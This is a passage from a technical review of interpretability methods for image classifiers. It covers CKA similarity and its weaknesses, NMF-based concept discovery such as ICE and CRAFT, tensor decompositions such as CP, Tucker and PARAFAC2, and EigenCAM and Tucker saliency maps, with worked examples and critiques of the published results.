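\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},
$$

where $D$ is another measure of the number of directions in use. The formula also covers a single outlier, since after centring it makes no difference whether one image moves or all the others do. With 3,000 images, $D=16$ and an outlier of average size before the move, the score drops from 1 to about 0.001.

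The moved images need not be faulty. If we push all the images of one class further from the boundary that separates them from another class, a linear classifier gives exactly the same answers, but CKA can become very low. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce either high or low CKA scores while hardly changing the networks' behaviour.

These findings also weaken the earlier check of stability under different penalties. A few strong factors alone could produce its high CKA scores, even if several weak ones had changed completely.

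### The subspace version

In their 2025 case study, Saini and colleagues addressed CKA's neglect of small directions. They used a low-rank version of the group's earlier subspace clustering. In its simplest form, for an activation matrix $X$ of low rank, the method finds

$$
\min_C\ \operatorname{rank}(C)\quad\text{such that}\quad X=XC,
$$

where column $k$ of $C$ lists how much of each image goes into rebuilding image $k$. The solution is $C=VV^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions over the images from the SVD of $X$. The singular values have disappeared from it, so strong and weak directions count equally. If we put two such tables into CKA, with $r$ directions in one and $s$ in the other, the formula becomes

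$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{rs}}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{s}(v_i^{\top}w_j)^2 .
$$

In the two-direction example, deleting the weaker direction now reduces the score to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. For real networks, Saini and colleagues used a noise-tolerant version and usually kept enough directions to explain 80% of the variance.

They tested both scores on five ResNet-20 networks for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They simplified the activations of the last five layers by keeping only some of the principal components. They then measured how similar the simplified activations were to the originals, and how much the simplification changed the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations. A useful similarity score should fall as the change in accuracy grows, so the ideal correlation is −1.

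| Change to the activations | Dataset | Subspace version | Ordinary CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding components, largest first | CIFAR-10 | −0.88 to −0.90 | −0.95 to −0.97 |
| | CIFAR-100 | −0.98 to −0.99 | −0.84 to −0.85 |
| Removing components, smallest first | CIFAR-10 | −0.93 to −0.95 | −0.44 to −0.62 |
| | CIFAR-100 | −0.94 to −0.96 | −0.53 to −0.57 |

The ranges are for the averages of the five networks. Ordinary CKA is slightly better in the first row and much worse when the small components disappear. In that test, its correlations also varied widely across the layers, with a standard deviation above 0.6 in nine of the ten networks. Given these averages, at least one layer in each of those nine networks must have had a positive correlation, meaning that the score there tended to rise as the change in accuracy grew.

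The subspace version probably doesn't solve the outlier problem. If one image lies far enough from the rest, its direction explains more than 80% of the variance by itself, and the selection rule discards all other directions. This follows from the formula, but Saini and colleagues did not test it.

### Networks that memorise

The 2025 study also improves on the 2018 experiment with badly trained networks. Saini and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after giving half the images random labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising them. Unlike the 2018 digit networks, these trained for 200 epochs, so too little training cannot explain their faults. In one set of ResNet-20s for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91% to 93% with correct labels and 64% to 68% with half the labels random.

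The two kinds of network represented the images in similar ways until the last few layers, where they differed markedly. This may help explain why the digit networks of 2018 differed most clearly in their second layer. It also suggests that a coupled factorisation, in which the large early layers usually have the most influence, is badly suited to detecting this fault. Examining the last layers separately would work better.

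The networks in this comparison differ in more than their labels. Those with correct labels trained for 164 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001, and the others for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a different learning rate schedule. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so it could change the representations even if the labels were the same.

Saini and colleagues also used the subspaces to measure how well each layer separates the classes. They rebuilt each image using only the images of one class at a time, and assigned it to the class that left the smallest error. Across the layers of the networks with half-random labels, this method's accuracy correlated with that of a trained linear probe at 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for a similar method based on plain products of activations. The subspace method avoids training a probe for every layer, but it needs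 class labels, and the main attraction of the 2018 proposal was that it did not.

The correlation also depends on the kind of network. It was only 0.54 to 0.71 for perceptrons (networks without convolutions) trained on CIFAR-100 with half-random labels. Saini and colleagues then replaced the ReLU in a ResNet-20 with a rational function (one polynomial divided by another). These networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and 43% to 49% with half-random ones. The accuracy gap was larger than for the ReLU networks, but the subspace scores, ordinary CKA and linear probes were all worse at distinguishing the networks that generalised from those that memorised.

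## Factorising one layer position by position

Flattening can split a single feature into several factors, one for each position, as the earlier petal example showed. Most other researchers who apply NMF to convolutional networks avoid this problem by arranging the activations differently.

Take one layer with $c$ channels, each a grid of $h$ by $w$ positions. For every position of every image, the analyst writes the $c$ activations at that position as one row. With $n$ images, this gives a matrix $V$ with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns, which NMF approximates with $d$ factors:

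$$
V\approx SC,\qquad S\ge0\ \text{ of size } nhw\times d,\qquad C\ge0\ \text{ of size } d\times c .
$$

Each row of $C$ is a factor, which is a direction in channel space (a fixed mix of channels) with no information about position. Column $r$ of $S$ contains the weight of factor $r$ at every position of every image. If we split that column into $n$ pieces and reshape each into an $h$ by $w$ grid, we get a heat map of the factor for each image.

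### A worked example

Suppose there are two images, four positions in each, and three channels. The first four rows below are the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right of image 1, and the last four are the same positions in image 2:

$$
V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&3\\0&1&3\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\\0&0&0\\4&2&0\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\\0&1\\0&1\\0&1\\1&1\\0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.
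$$

Call the first factor "petal" and the second "water". Folding the columns of $S$ gives the heat maps:

$$
\text{petal: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{water: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The petal is at the top left of image 1 and on the right of image 2, and the same factor detects it in both images. At the top right of image 2, both factors are present.

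If we flatten the same activations instead, we get 12 neurons and two images. An exact fit again needs two factors, but Gillis and Rajkó's condition implies that only one exact fit exists, with one factor for each image. Neither factor describes petals. Both images show a petal and some water, but neither appears in the same place in both images, so the two flattened columns have a cosine similarity of only 0.09. If we first sum each channel over the positions, the similarity rises to 0.91. Flattening would do better with thousands of images.

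The new arrangement also has drawbacks. The order of the rows does not affect the fit, so no factor can represent a layout such as sky above grass. The factorisation no longer gives a picture tied to fixed pixels, and each image has a map of weights for each factor instead of a single weight. The layers are no longer connected, because each has its own grid and factorisation. Stretching the grids to a common size and sharing $S$ between layers could probably restore the connection, but the methods below mostly treat one layer at a time.

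The reconstruction errors of the two arrangements are not comparable at the same number of factors, because the factorisations can differ in size. For 3,000 images and the last stage of the usual ResNet-18 for small images (512 channels of 4 by 4 values), 20 factors require about 224,000 numbers with flattening and 970,000 position by position, so a lower error position by position would not be surprising.

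### Matching parts across photographs

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, used this arrangement to find the same object or part in a set of photographs, a task known as co-segmentation. They factorised the whole set's activations together, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, and enlarged each heat map to the size of its photograph. With five factors, their program could process over 6,000 images at once, in less than a millisecond each.

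The number of factors controls how finely the method divides an object. For photographs of a gymnast, one factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. NMF does not force the factors to nest this way, so the pattern is some evidence about how the network arranges body parts. The method also found parts of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, although neither is an ImageNet class and one of the sets had only five images.

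To score the maps, Collins and colleagues kept the positions above the 75th percentile for each factor and compared this mask with a hand-drawn one. The score is the area the two masks share, as a percentage of the area they cover together. These results are for whole objects, with one factor. The refined version adds a step that fits the blurry map to the edges in the photograph.

| Image set | One factor | One factor, refined | Best earlier method |
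|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnastics | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

Collins and colleagues describe their method as comparable with the earlier ones, which seems too favourable for three of the five sets. Part of the gap may come from the cut-off, which keeps about a quarter of all positions whatever the size of the object. If the object fills half of the frame, a mask of that size cannot score above 50.

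The method did better at drawing boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 classes and much more varied photographs. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box by more than 50%. With the refined maps, 43.5% of boxes were correct on average, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. Results varied a good deal by class. For dogs, the unrefined maps scored 67% and the best earlier method 51%, but for cars the refined maps scored 52% and the best earlier method 65%. Each set contained photographs of one known class, so the procedure does use some label information.

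For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues looked at five of about 140 images to name three factors. On cows, the refined maps scored 45 for heads, 59 for the neck and torso, and 25 for legs, compared with 42, 61 and 31 for a supervised method designed for body parts. On horses, the supervised method scored much higher on all three parts. Five minutes of labelling therefore gives a usable but rough part detector, at least for some animals.

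Some factors showed distinctions that the labels did not cover. Two of the three factors for motorbikes matched "wheel", but the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. With four factors, one picked out riders, who appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs. Matches with labelled parts were distinctly worse for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks, so these results may not carry over to the ResNets that Saini and Papalexakis studied.

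### Groups made for a single image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already applied NMF to positions and channels in March 2018, although Collins and colleagues seem not to have known of it. It uses GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and factorises the activations for one image at a time. Each group of neurons has a heat map and an icon, a synthetic image optimised to activate the group strongly. The user sees perhaps six groups instead of tens of thousands of neurons. EigenCAM, a later method, also works on one image, but with an SVD.

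The groups are specific to that image, and according to the article, they would not work well on another. This approach suits someone who wants to understand one surprising prediction, but it doesn't help determine whether the network processes two photographs similarly, because that requires factors common to both.

The article also proposes a way to connect layers. Suppose we have found two groups in a later layer, and a neuron in an earlier layer has an activation of 6. We estimate the neuron's influence on each group by multiplying its activation by the gradient. If the influences are 2 and −1, we ignore the signs and split the 6 into 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. We split every activation this way, factorise the enlarged matrix, and then merge the split channels again. The resulting groups in the earlier layer tend to feed into particular groups in the later one.

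Of the methods here, this comes closest to the shared $F$ of the coupled factorisation, but it connects neurons that affect one another, whereas sharing $F$ connects neurons that respond to the same images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents the procedure as provisional and acknowledges its drawback, which is that a channel may end up in separate factors merely because its influence differs between positions.

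### From factors to class scores

A heat map shows where a factor is active but not how much it affects the network's answer. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) connects a factor's location to its importance with a method called ICE. ICE builds on ACE, an earlier method that cuts photographs into segments and clusters them by their activations. ICE uses positions instead of segments and factorisation instead of clustering, with a separate factorisation for each class.

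Many classifiers, including ResNets, average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its positions and then apply one linear layer. Let $w$ be the linear layer's weights for one class and $b$ its constant. If $V=SC+U$, where $U$ is the part that the factors miss, and bars denote averages over one image's positions, then the class score is

$$
\bar v\,w+b=\bar s\,(Cw)+\bar u\,w+b .
$$

The entries of $Cw$ are the factors' weights for the class, and they are the same for every image. In the worked example, let $w=(1,\,0.5,\,-0.2)^{\top}$ and $b=0$. The petal factor has a weight of $2+0.5=2.5$ and the water factor a weight of $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. Image 1 averages 0.25 petal and 0.5 water, so its score is $0.625-0.05=0.575$. Image 2 has three times as much petal and scores 1.825.

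This calculation is exact only for the last layer. For earlier layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate each factor's weight by averaging gradients over many images, but its true effect can vary between images.

ICE illustrates a factor with the images that have the highest average weight for it, and highlights the positions where the heat map, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. A full explanation of one prediction shows these example images, where the factor appears in the new photograph, and how much it contributes to the score.

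Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means also fits the formula $V\approx SC$, but each row of $S$ has a single 1 and the rest zeros. It therefore needs a separate cluster to represent a position with both petal and water, and another to represent a stronger petal. An exact fit in the worked example would take five clusters, compared with two NMF factors.

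Zhang and colleagues fitted PCA, NMF and k-means to a ResNet-50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and to another ResNet-50 for 200 classes of birds, with between 5 and 50 factors. PCA preserved the network's output best, NMF was close but fell further behind as the number of factors grew, and k-means was worst. With at least 30 factors, replacing the real activations with the PCA or NMF reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. They prefer NMF because people matched image regions to concepts much better with it than with PCA.

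Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Heatmaps*, without the human study. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the reconstruction errors were 0.38 for PCA, 0.40 for NMF and 0.50 for k-means. The instability scores, where lower is better, were 0.28 for PCA, 0.09 for NMF and 0.01 for k-means. NMF is a compromise between PCA, which had the lowest error, and k-means, which gave the most repeatable results.

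ICE fits each class separately, so if a network uses blue sky to recognise both aeroplanes and birds, ICE produces a sky factor for each class. The analyst would have to compare the rows of $C$ from the two fits to see that the factors are the same. The coupled method avoids this problem.

### Crops, sub-concepts and Sobol scores

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used one row per image crop instead of one per position. They collected the images that a network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, cut many crops from them, and enlarged each crop to the network's usual input size. They then averaged each channel over the crop's positions to get its row. NMF works as before, and the crops with the highest weights on a factor illustrate it. For chainsaws, the factors of a ResNet-50 seemed to represent the engine, the blade, people's heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

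ICE's matrix has no column for position, so factorising it does not by itself make grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for separating the two, but their criticism applies to flattening, and so to the coupled factorisation.

CRAFT's first addition is to repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer. A classifier's last layers bring images of the same class together, as in neural collapse, and may merge things that the network distinguished earlier. If a factor looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights on it, records their activations in an earlier layer, and factorises those. The resulting tree of concepts and sub-concepts connects layers through a shared set of crops, so the analyst can follow one concept backwards. Unlike in the coupled method, the layers do not share a common set of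 factors.

The second addition is a score for how much each factor affects the output. Gradients measure only the effect of a tiny change, and they are often noisy. Fel and colleagues instead multiply each factor's weight $u_i$ by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and pass them through the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of factor $i$ is

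$$
T_i=\frac{\mathbb E_{m_{-i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{m_i}(Y\mid m_{-i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},
$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $m_i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when we fix every other factor and vary only this one.

For image 1 in the worked example, the output is $0.625\,m_1-0.05\,m_2$. The variance of each term is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the indices are 0.994 for petal and 0.006 for water. Squaring removes the sign, so a factor that lowers the class score gets the same index as one that raises it by the same amount, and the analyst has to check the direction separately.

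The index also includes the joint effects of factors. If the network responds only when both factors are present, with $Y=m_1m_2$, each index is $4/7$. The two add up to more than 1 because the joint effect counts towards both. With many factors, CRAFT estimates the indices from a carefully spread random sample. Its ranking of the factors was more faithful to the network than one based on gradients.

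The third addition recovers the location of a factor, which averaging over a crop has removed. Grad-CAM and similar methods can draw a map for any quantity whose derivative they can calculate, so CRAFT needs the derivative of a factor's weight with respect to the activations. The weights for a new image come from a non-negative least-squares fit, which has no single formula. But for a small enough change in the activations $a$, written as a row, the weights at zero normally stay there. If $C_+$ contains only the factors with positive weights, then

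$$
u_+=a\,C_+^{\top}(C_+C_+^{\top})^{-1},
$$

and the derivative follows directly. CRAFT uses a more general version of this reasoning, known as implicit differentiation, which also covers the fitting of the factors themselves.

In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows only where the important region is. CRAFT identified two influential factors, one for dirt and one that looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. This explanation is plausible and much more specific than a heat map. In a study of whether such explanations help people predict a network's behaviour, CRAFT helped on two of three tasks.

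*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, separates methods of this kind into two steps, extracting concepts and estimating their importance. The steps are largely independent, so there is no obvious obstacle to calculating Sobol scores for the coupled factorisation. The analyst would scale one factor's contribution to a layer's activations and see how the output changes.

### The case against linear factors

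All these methods assume that the activations at a position are a weighted sum of fixed directions. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that this assumption is too simple, especially for classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a few directions will describe it badly, much as it took dozens of factors to describe one angle of rotation in the rotated-digits example.

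TraNCE replaces NMF with a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks. One compresses each row of $V$ to a few numbers, called a code, and the other rebuilds the row from the code. Adding random noise during training makes similar codes more likely to produce similar activations. Akpudo and colleagues use 32 non-negative numbers per position and arrange them into 32 heat maps.

To avoid a sharp cut-off, they colour the maps using a Bessel function, a wave that gradually dies away. This is an odd choice, because the function does not rise steadily. For the simplest Bessel function, $J_0$, the product $zJ_0(z)$ peaks when the weight $z$ is about 1.26 and returns to zero at about 2.40. Unless the weights stay small, the strongest positions could therefore look weak.

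The evidence for non-linear factors is thin. Akpudo and colleagues compared the methods on four classes and two networks, scoring each method by the average of two measures of agreement with the network's predictions. TraNCE scored highest in five of the eight cases. It beat ICE with NMF by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but its lead over CRAFT, which also uses NMF, was never more than 0.4 points. ICE with PCA, another linear method, scored highest in one case. These margins do not support the authors' claim to prove the need for non-linear reconstruction.

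Many of the concepts were also duplicates. By their own count, only 15 to 24 of the 32 were clearly distinct, depending on the class and the network. Because the last step of a ResNet is linear, linear factors such as those in ICE have exact contributions to the score, which a curved description loses. To give each concept a direction and a contribution, TraNCE has to approximate the rebuilding network by a single matrix, which brings back the assumption of linearity that it set out to remove.

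Linear factors are still used in work on language models. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applies semi-NMF to model activations, and the resulting features are sparse combinations of neurons that fire together.

### Classifiers built on the factors

Hossain and colleagues use NMF factors to build a new classifier, whereas the methods so far explain an existing network. They cut each image into overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, pass the patches through a frozen network, and factorise the resulting activations into 6 to 16 concepts. For a new image, they calculate how strongly each patch matches each concept and set weak matches to zero. Each concept becomes a graph node that holds the average of the patches' activations, weighted by how well each patch matches the concept. A graph attention network, which learns how much each node should draw on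 the others, then predicts the class.

They tested the classifier on three collections of skin photographs, where it had to separate melanomas from harmless moles, and on ImageNet images of ambulances and recreational vehicles. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 alone | With concept graph | MobileNet-V2 alone | With concept graph |
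|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| PH2 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Derm7pt | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet vehicles | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.956 |

The graph improved ResNet-50 and worsened MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, on every dataset. The most striking result is for PH2, where the classifier used an average of only two of its ten concepts per image. But PH2 has 200 images, about 30 of them for testing, and the plain ResNet-50's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.096 between runs.

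It is also doubtful how much the concepts limit what the classifier can use. Each node contains a full set of averaged activations, not just a concept's weight, so the graph network can pick up information that has little to do with the concept's name. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the graph network with a linear classifier, the AUC fell below that of the plain ResNet-50 on all four datasets. In any case, the explanation applies to the new classifier, not to how the original ResNet-50 reached its answers.

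### How the coupled method compares

According to Schwalbe's review, the coupled factorisation needs much more memory than ICE because it fits pixels and individual neurons at once, but it links concepts to parts of the input slightly more directly.

For the same layer and images, the activations take up equal memory in both arrangements, and the position-by-position fit has more weights to store. The coupled method needs more memory because it holds several layers and the pixels together, including large early layers, while ICE usually takes one late layer and one class. After the fit, however, ICE requires much less storage. For the last stage of the small ResNet-18, 20 factors take up about 10,000 numbers as mixes of channels, compared with 164,000 as weights on individual neurons.

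The coupled method's link to the input is more direct in that it gives every pixel a weight at full resolution, while ICE has to enlarge a coarse grid. But those pixel weights are the same for every image, whereas an ICE heat map shows where an object is in each image. Schwalbe's classification lists both methods as producing a mask from individual positions. This is accurate for ICE, but the coupled factorisation gives each image only one weight per factor, so it can indicate that a photograph contains a flower but not where the flower is.

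## Tensor factorisations that keep layers, channels and positions apart

One layer's activations for a set of images form an array with an axis for images, an axis for channels and two axes for position. The methods so far flatten this array into a matrix by merging axes. The coupled factorisation merges channels with positions, while ICE and its relatives merge positions with images. Each merge discards some of the array's structure. For example, shuffling the rows of the flattened matrix only shuffles the rows of its factors. Tensor models keep the axes separate and give each one its own weights.

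### CP: one pattern per axis

The simplest tensor model is the CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition, also called PARAFAC. For position $i$, channel $j$ and image $k$, it approximates the activation by

$$
x_{ijk}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{d}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}.
$$

Each factor is a rank-one term, which multiplies one pattern over positions, one mix of channels and one weight per image.

Take two positions (top and bottom), two channels and two photographs. A "sky" factor sits at the top with the channel mix $(2,1)$, and a "grass" factor sits at the bottom with the mix $(0,1)$. The first photograph has 1 unit of sky and 2 of grass, and the second has 3 of sky and 1 of grass. With positions as rows and channels as columns, the activations are

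$$
X_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
X_2=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
M_{\text{sky}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
M_{\text{grass}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

An unconstrained matrix factorisation could replace the two patterns with mixtures of them, and non-negativity rules out only some of these mixtures. CP rules them all out here because each of its patterns must have rank one. The photographs have different proportions of sky and grass, so the patterns in any other two-factor model must have the form $sM_{\text{sky}}+tM_{\text{grass}}$. This matrix has determinant $2st$, so it has rank one only if $s$ or $t$ is zero. The factors are therefore unique apart from their order and scale, even though neither photograph contains only sky or only grass.

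Panagakis and colleagues note that CP is unique under mild algebraic assumptions. The best-known condition is due to Kruskal, and Kolda and Bader (2008), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, survey it with others. Let $k_A$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_A$ columns of the position matrix is linearly independent, and define $k_B$ and $k_C$ in the same way for channels and images. An exact CP model is unique if

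$$
k_A+k_B+k_C\ \ge\ 2d+2 .
$$

The example just meets this condition, with $2+2+2=6$. The last stage of the small ResNet-18 has 16 positions, so with 20 factors the left side can reach $16+20+20=56$, well above the 42 required. This condition is much easier to satisfy than those for NMF, which require enough zeros in the right places.

CP separates two factors only if their patterns differ on every axis, and centred objects in photographs like those in CIFAR may well not differ enough in position. Suppose the flower factor and the frog factor have the same position pattern, concentrated in the middle of the frame. Their sum is that pattern multiplied by a rank-2 matrix over channels and images, which we can usually factorise in many ways.

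CP also has the position problem from the petal example, because each factor has a single layout for all images. Every CP model is also a flattened factorisation in which each neuron column is the product of a position pattern and a channel mix, so CP's best error can't be lower than that of a flattened model with the same number of factors and the same sign constraints. But CP needs fewer numbers, about 71,000 for 3,000 images and 20 factors in that last stage, compared with 224,000 for the flattened model. Choosing the number of factors is no easier, since even computing the exact rank of a tensor is NP-hard, as Panagakis and colleagues point out.

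### Tucker: a core that combines the patterns

If we add a photograph of a lake that reflects the sky, the sky's channel mix appears at both the top and the bottom of that photograph, and CP needs a third factor. This could be "sky colour at the bottom", with the lake photograph containing two factors, or "sky colour everywhere", with the lake photograph containing one. Both versions fit exactly with non-negative weights, so the factorisation is no longer unique.

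The Tucker decomposition handles this photograph more naturally. It has a separate basis for each axis and a core array $g$ that records how strongly each combination occurs:

$$
x_{ijk}\approx\sum_{p,q,s}g_{pqs}\,u_{ip}\,v_{jq}\,w_{ks}.
$$

The two positions and two channel mixes are enough for all three photographs, because the core can pair the sky mix with either position. The bases can also differ in size, such as 5 position patterns and 40 channel mixes. CP is the special case in which the bases have equal size and the core is zero except where $p=q=s$.

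The Tucker model is not unique because its flexible core lets us rotate any basis and undo the rotation in the core without changing the product. The usual remedy is to require orthonormal bases and order the directions by size, which gives the higher-order SVD (HOSVD). This fixes the directions mathematically, but it brings back negative values and makes the factors hard to interpret, as in the SVD.

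### PARAFAC2: layers of different widths

Neither model can use layers as an axis directly, because an array needs the same number of neurons in every slice and layers differ in width. PARAFAC2 removes this requirement. In the notation of the coupled factorisation, it approximates each layer by

$$
A_j\approx O_j\,\operatorname{diag}(s_j)\,F,\qquad O_j^{\top}O_j=\Phi\ \text{ for every layer } j .
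$$

All layers share $F$, which describes the images. Each layer has its own $O_j$, with one row per neuron, and its own list $s_j$ of factor strengths. PARAFAC2 is the coupled model without its sign constraints and penalties, but with an added condition on $O_j^{\top}O_j$. Without that condition, we could absorb the strengths into $O_j$.

The strengths let a factor be weaker in one layer than in another, which avoids the drawback of unit-length columns. The restriction is more troublesome because it forces the cosine similarity between any two factors to be the same in every layer, since the entries of $\Phi$ are the inner products between the factors' neuron patterns. In the ResNet-18 study, those similarities shrank from the shallowest layer to the deepest. An exact PARAFAC2 model cannot represent that change, which is one of the more interesting patterns in the coupled model's results.

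In 2018, Saini and Papalexakis mentioned preliminary agreement with PARAFAC2 in a single sentence, without giving numbers or specifying which results agreed. Similar reconstruction errors, for example, would be weak evidence that the factors matched.

PARAFAC2 can still recover patterns well when the data violate its restriction. Roald, Bhinge and colleagues (2019), in *Tracing Network Evolution Using the PARAFAC2 Model*, tested this on simulated brain data, with time windows instead of layers and groups of active brain locations that grew, shrank or moved over time, which breaks the restriction. With about 10% noise, the average match between the true and recovered groups was 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 for PARAFAC2, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for CP. Even without noise, PARAFAC2's match was only 0.97 to 0.98, partly because the restriction keeps each pattern's length constant, so growth has to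 appear in the strengths. On real brain scans, PARAFAC2's maps were noisier than CP's.

A rough count of equations suggests that two layers are too few to make the factors unique and that three leave no margin. If the fit is exact, the image similarities in layer $j$ are $A_j^{\top}A_j=F^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(s_j)\,\Phi\operatorname{diag}(s_j)F$, so each layer supplies $d(d+1)/2$ independent equations. With $K$ layers, the unknowns number $d^2$ for $F$ within the space it spans, $Kd$ for the strengths and $d(d+1)/2$ for $\Phi$, minus $2d$ scales that cannot be determined. At $K=3$ there are exactly as many equations as unknowns, whatever the number of factors. The ResNet-18 study used three layers. Its three colour matrices could serve as further slices, but they largely repeat one another.

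Combining PARAFAC2 with the coupled model's non-negative neuron patterns also takes extra work. A standard way to satisfy PARAFAC2's restriction is to build every $O_j$ by rotating one small common matrix into the layer's neuron space, and this rotation can turn positive entries negative.

### EigenCAM and Tucker Saliency Maps

In *Eigen-CAM*, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) arrange one image's activations in the last convolutional layer as a matrix $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They take its first right singular vector $v_1$, the strongest mix of channels, and use $Mv_1$ as a heat map. Unlike Grad-CAM, the method needs neither a target class nor gradients.

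EigenCAM was tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing boxes around the regions it highlighted and comparing them with the true boxes. It had the lowest error on four of five networks, including VGG-16, where its error was 48% and the best earlier method's was 55%. On the fifth, ResNet-101, an earlier method had an error of 48% and EigenCAM 55%. However, the earlier methods' figures covered only correctly classified images, while EigenCAM's covered all of them.

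Locating an object is also different from explaining a classification. In a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled", EigenCAM highlighted a collie. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this as a success because the features were sound even though the classification was wrong, but the highlighted collie doesn't explain why the network chose "dogsled".

Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, argue that EigenCAM loses spatial relationships when it merges height and width. Their Tucker Saliency Map (TSM) applies a Tucker decomposition to the array of channels, height and width, and takes the first vector $w$ of the channel basis. If $F_i$ is the grid of channel $i$, the map is

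$$
\mathrm{TSM}=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\Big|\sum_i w_iF_i\Big|\Big),
$$

where norm rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. A second version, MTSM, uses all the channel vectors $v_i$, weighted by their singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$
\mathrm{MTSM}=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Big|\sum_jv_{ij}F_j\Big|\Big).
$$

Putting the vectors from an ordinary SVD into the same formula gives a multivector version of EigenCAM.

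The main test multiplies each photograph by its map and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. If confidence goes from $p$ to $o$, the drop is $\max(0,p-o)/p$. The score is the average drop over 50,000 ImageNet photographs, given as a percentage, and lower is better. The first three networks below are supervised. The others learned without labels, so Bouayed and colleagues applied those networks' maps to the photographs and measured the drop in a separate supervised classifier of a similar design.

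| Network | EigenCAM | TSM | Multivector EigenCAM | MTSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.5 | 16.9 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 36.2 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 31.8 |
| VGG-16 | 47.3 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| SwAV | 31.9 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Barlow Twins | 41.7 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| VICRegL, ResNet-50 | 42.2 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| VICRegL, ConvNeXt | 40.7 | 17.4 | 17.1 | 17.9 |

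The journal version, *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2025), reports that TSM improves on EigenCAM by about 50%. This is consistent with the average drop on the self-supervised networks, which TSM cuts by 45% to 57%. Among the supervised networks, the cut is 56% for ResNet-50, about 43% for VGG-16 and only 15% for ConvNeXt. The preprint gives 57% for VGG-16, but that is TSM's average drop as a percentage of EigenCAM's. Grad-CAM, which uses the class label, does better than TSM on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with average drops of 13.0% and 17.6%.

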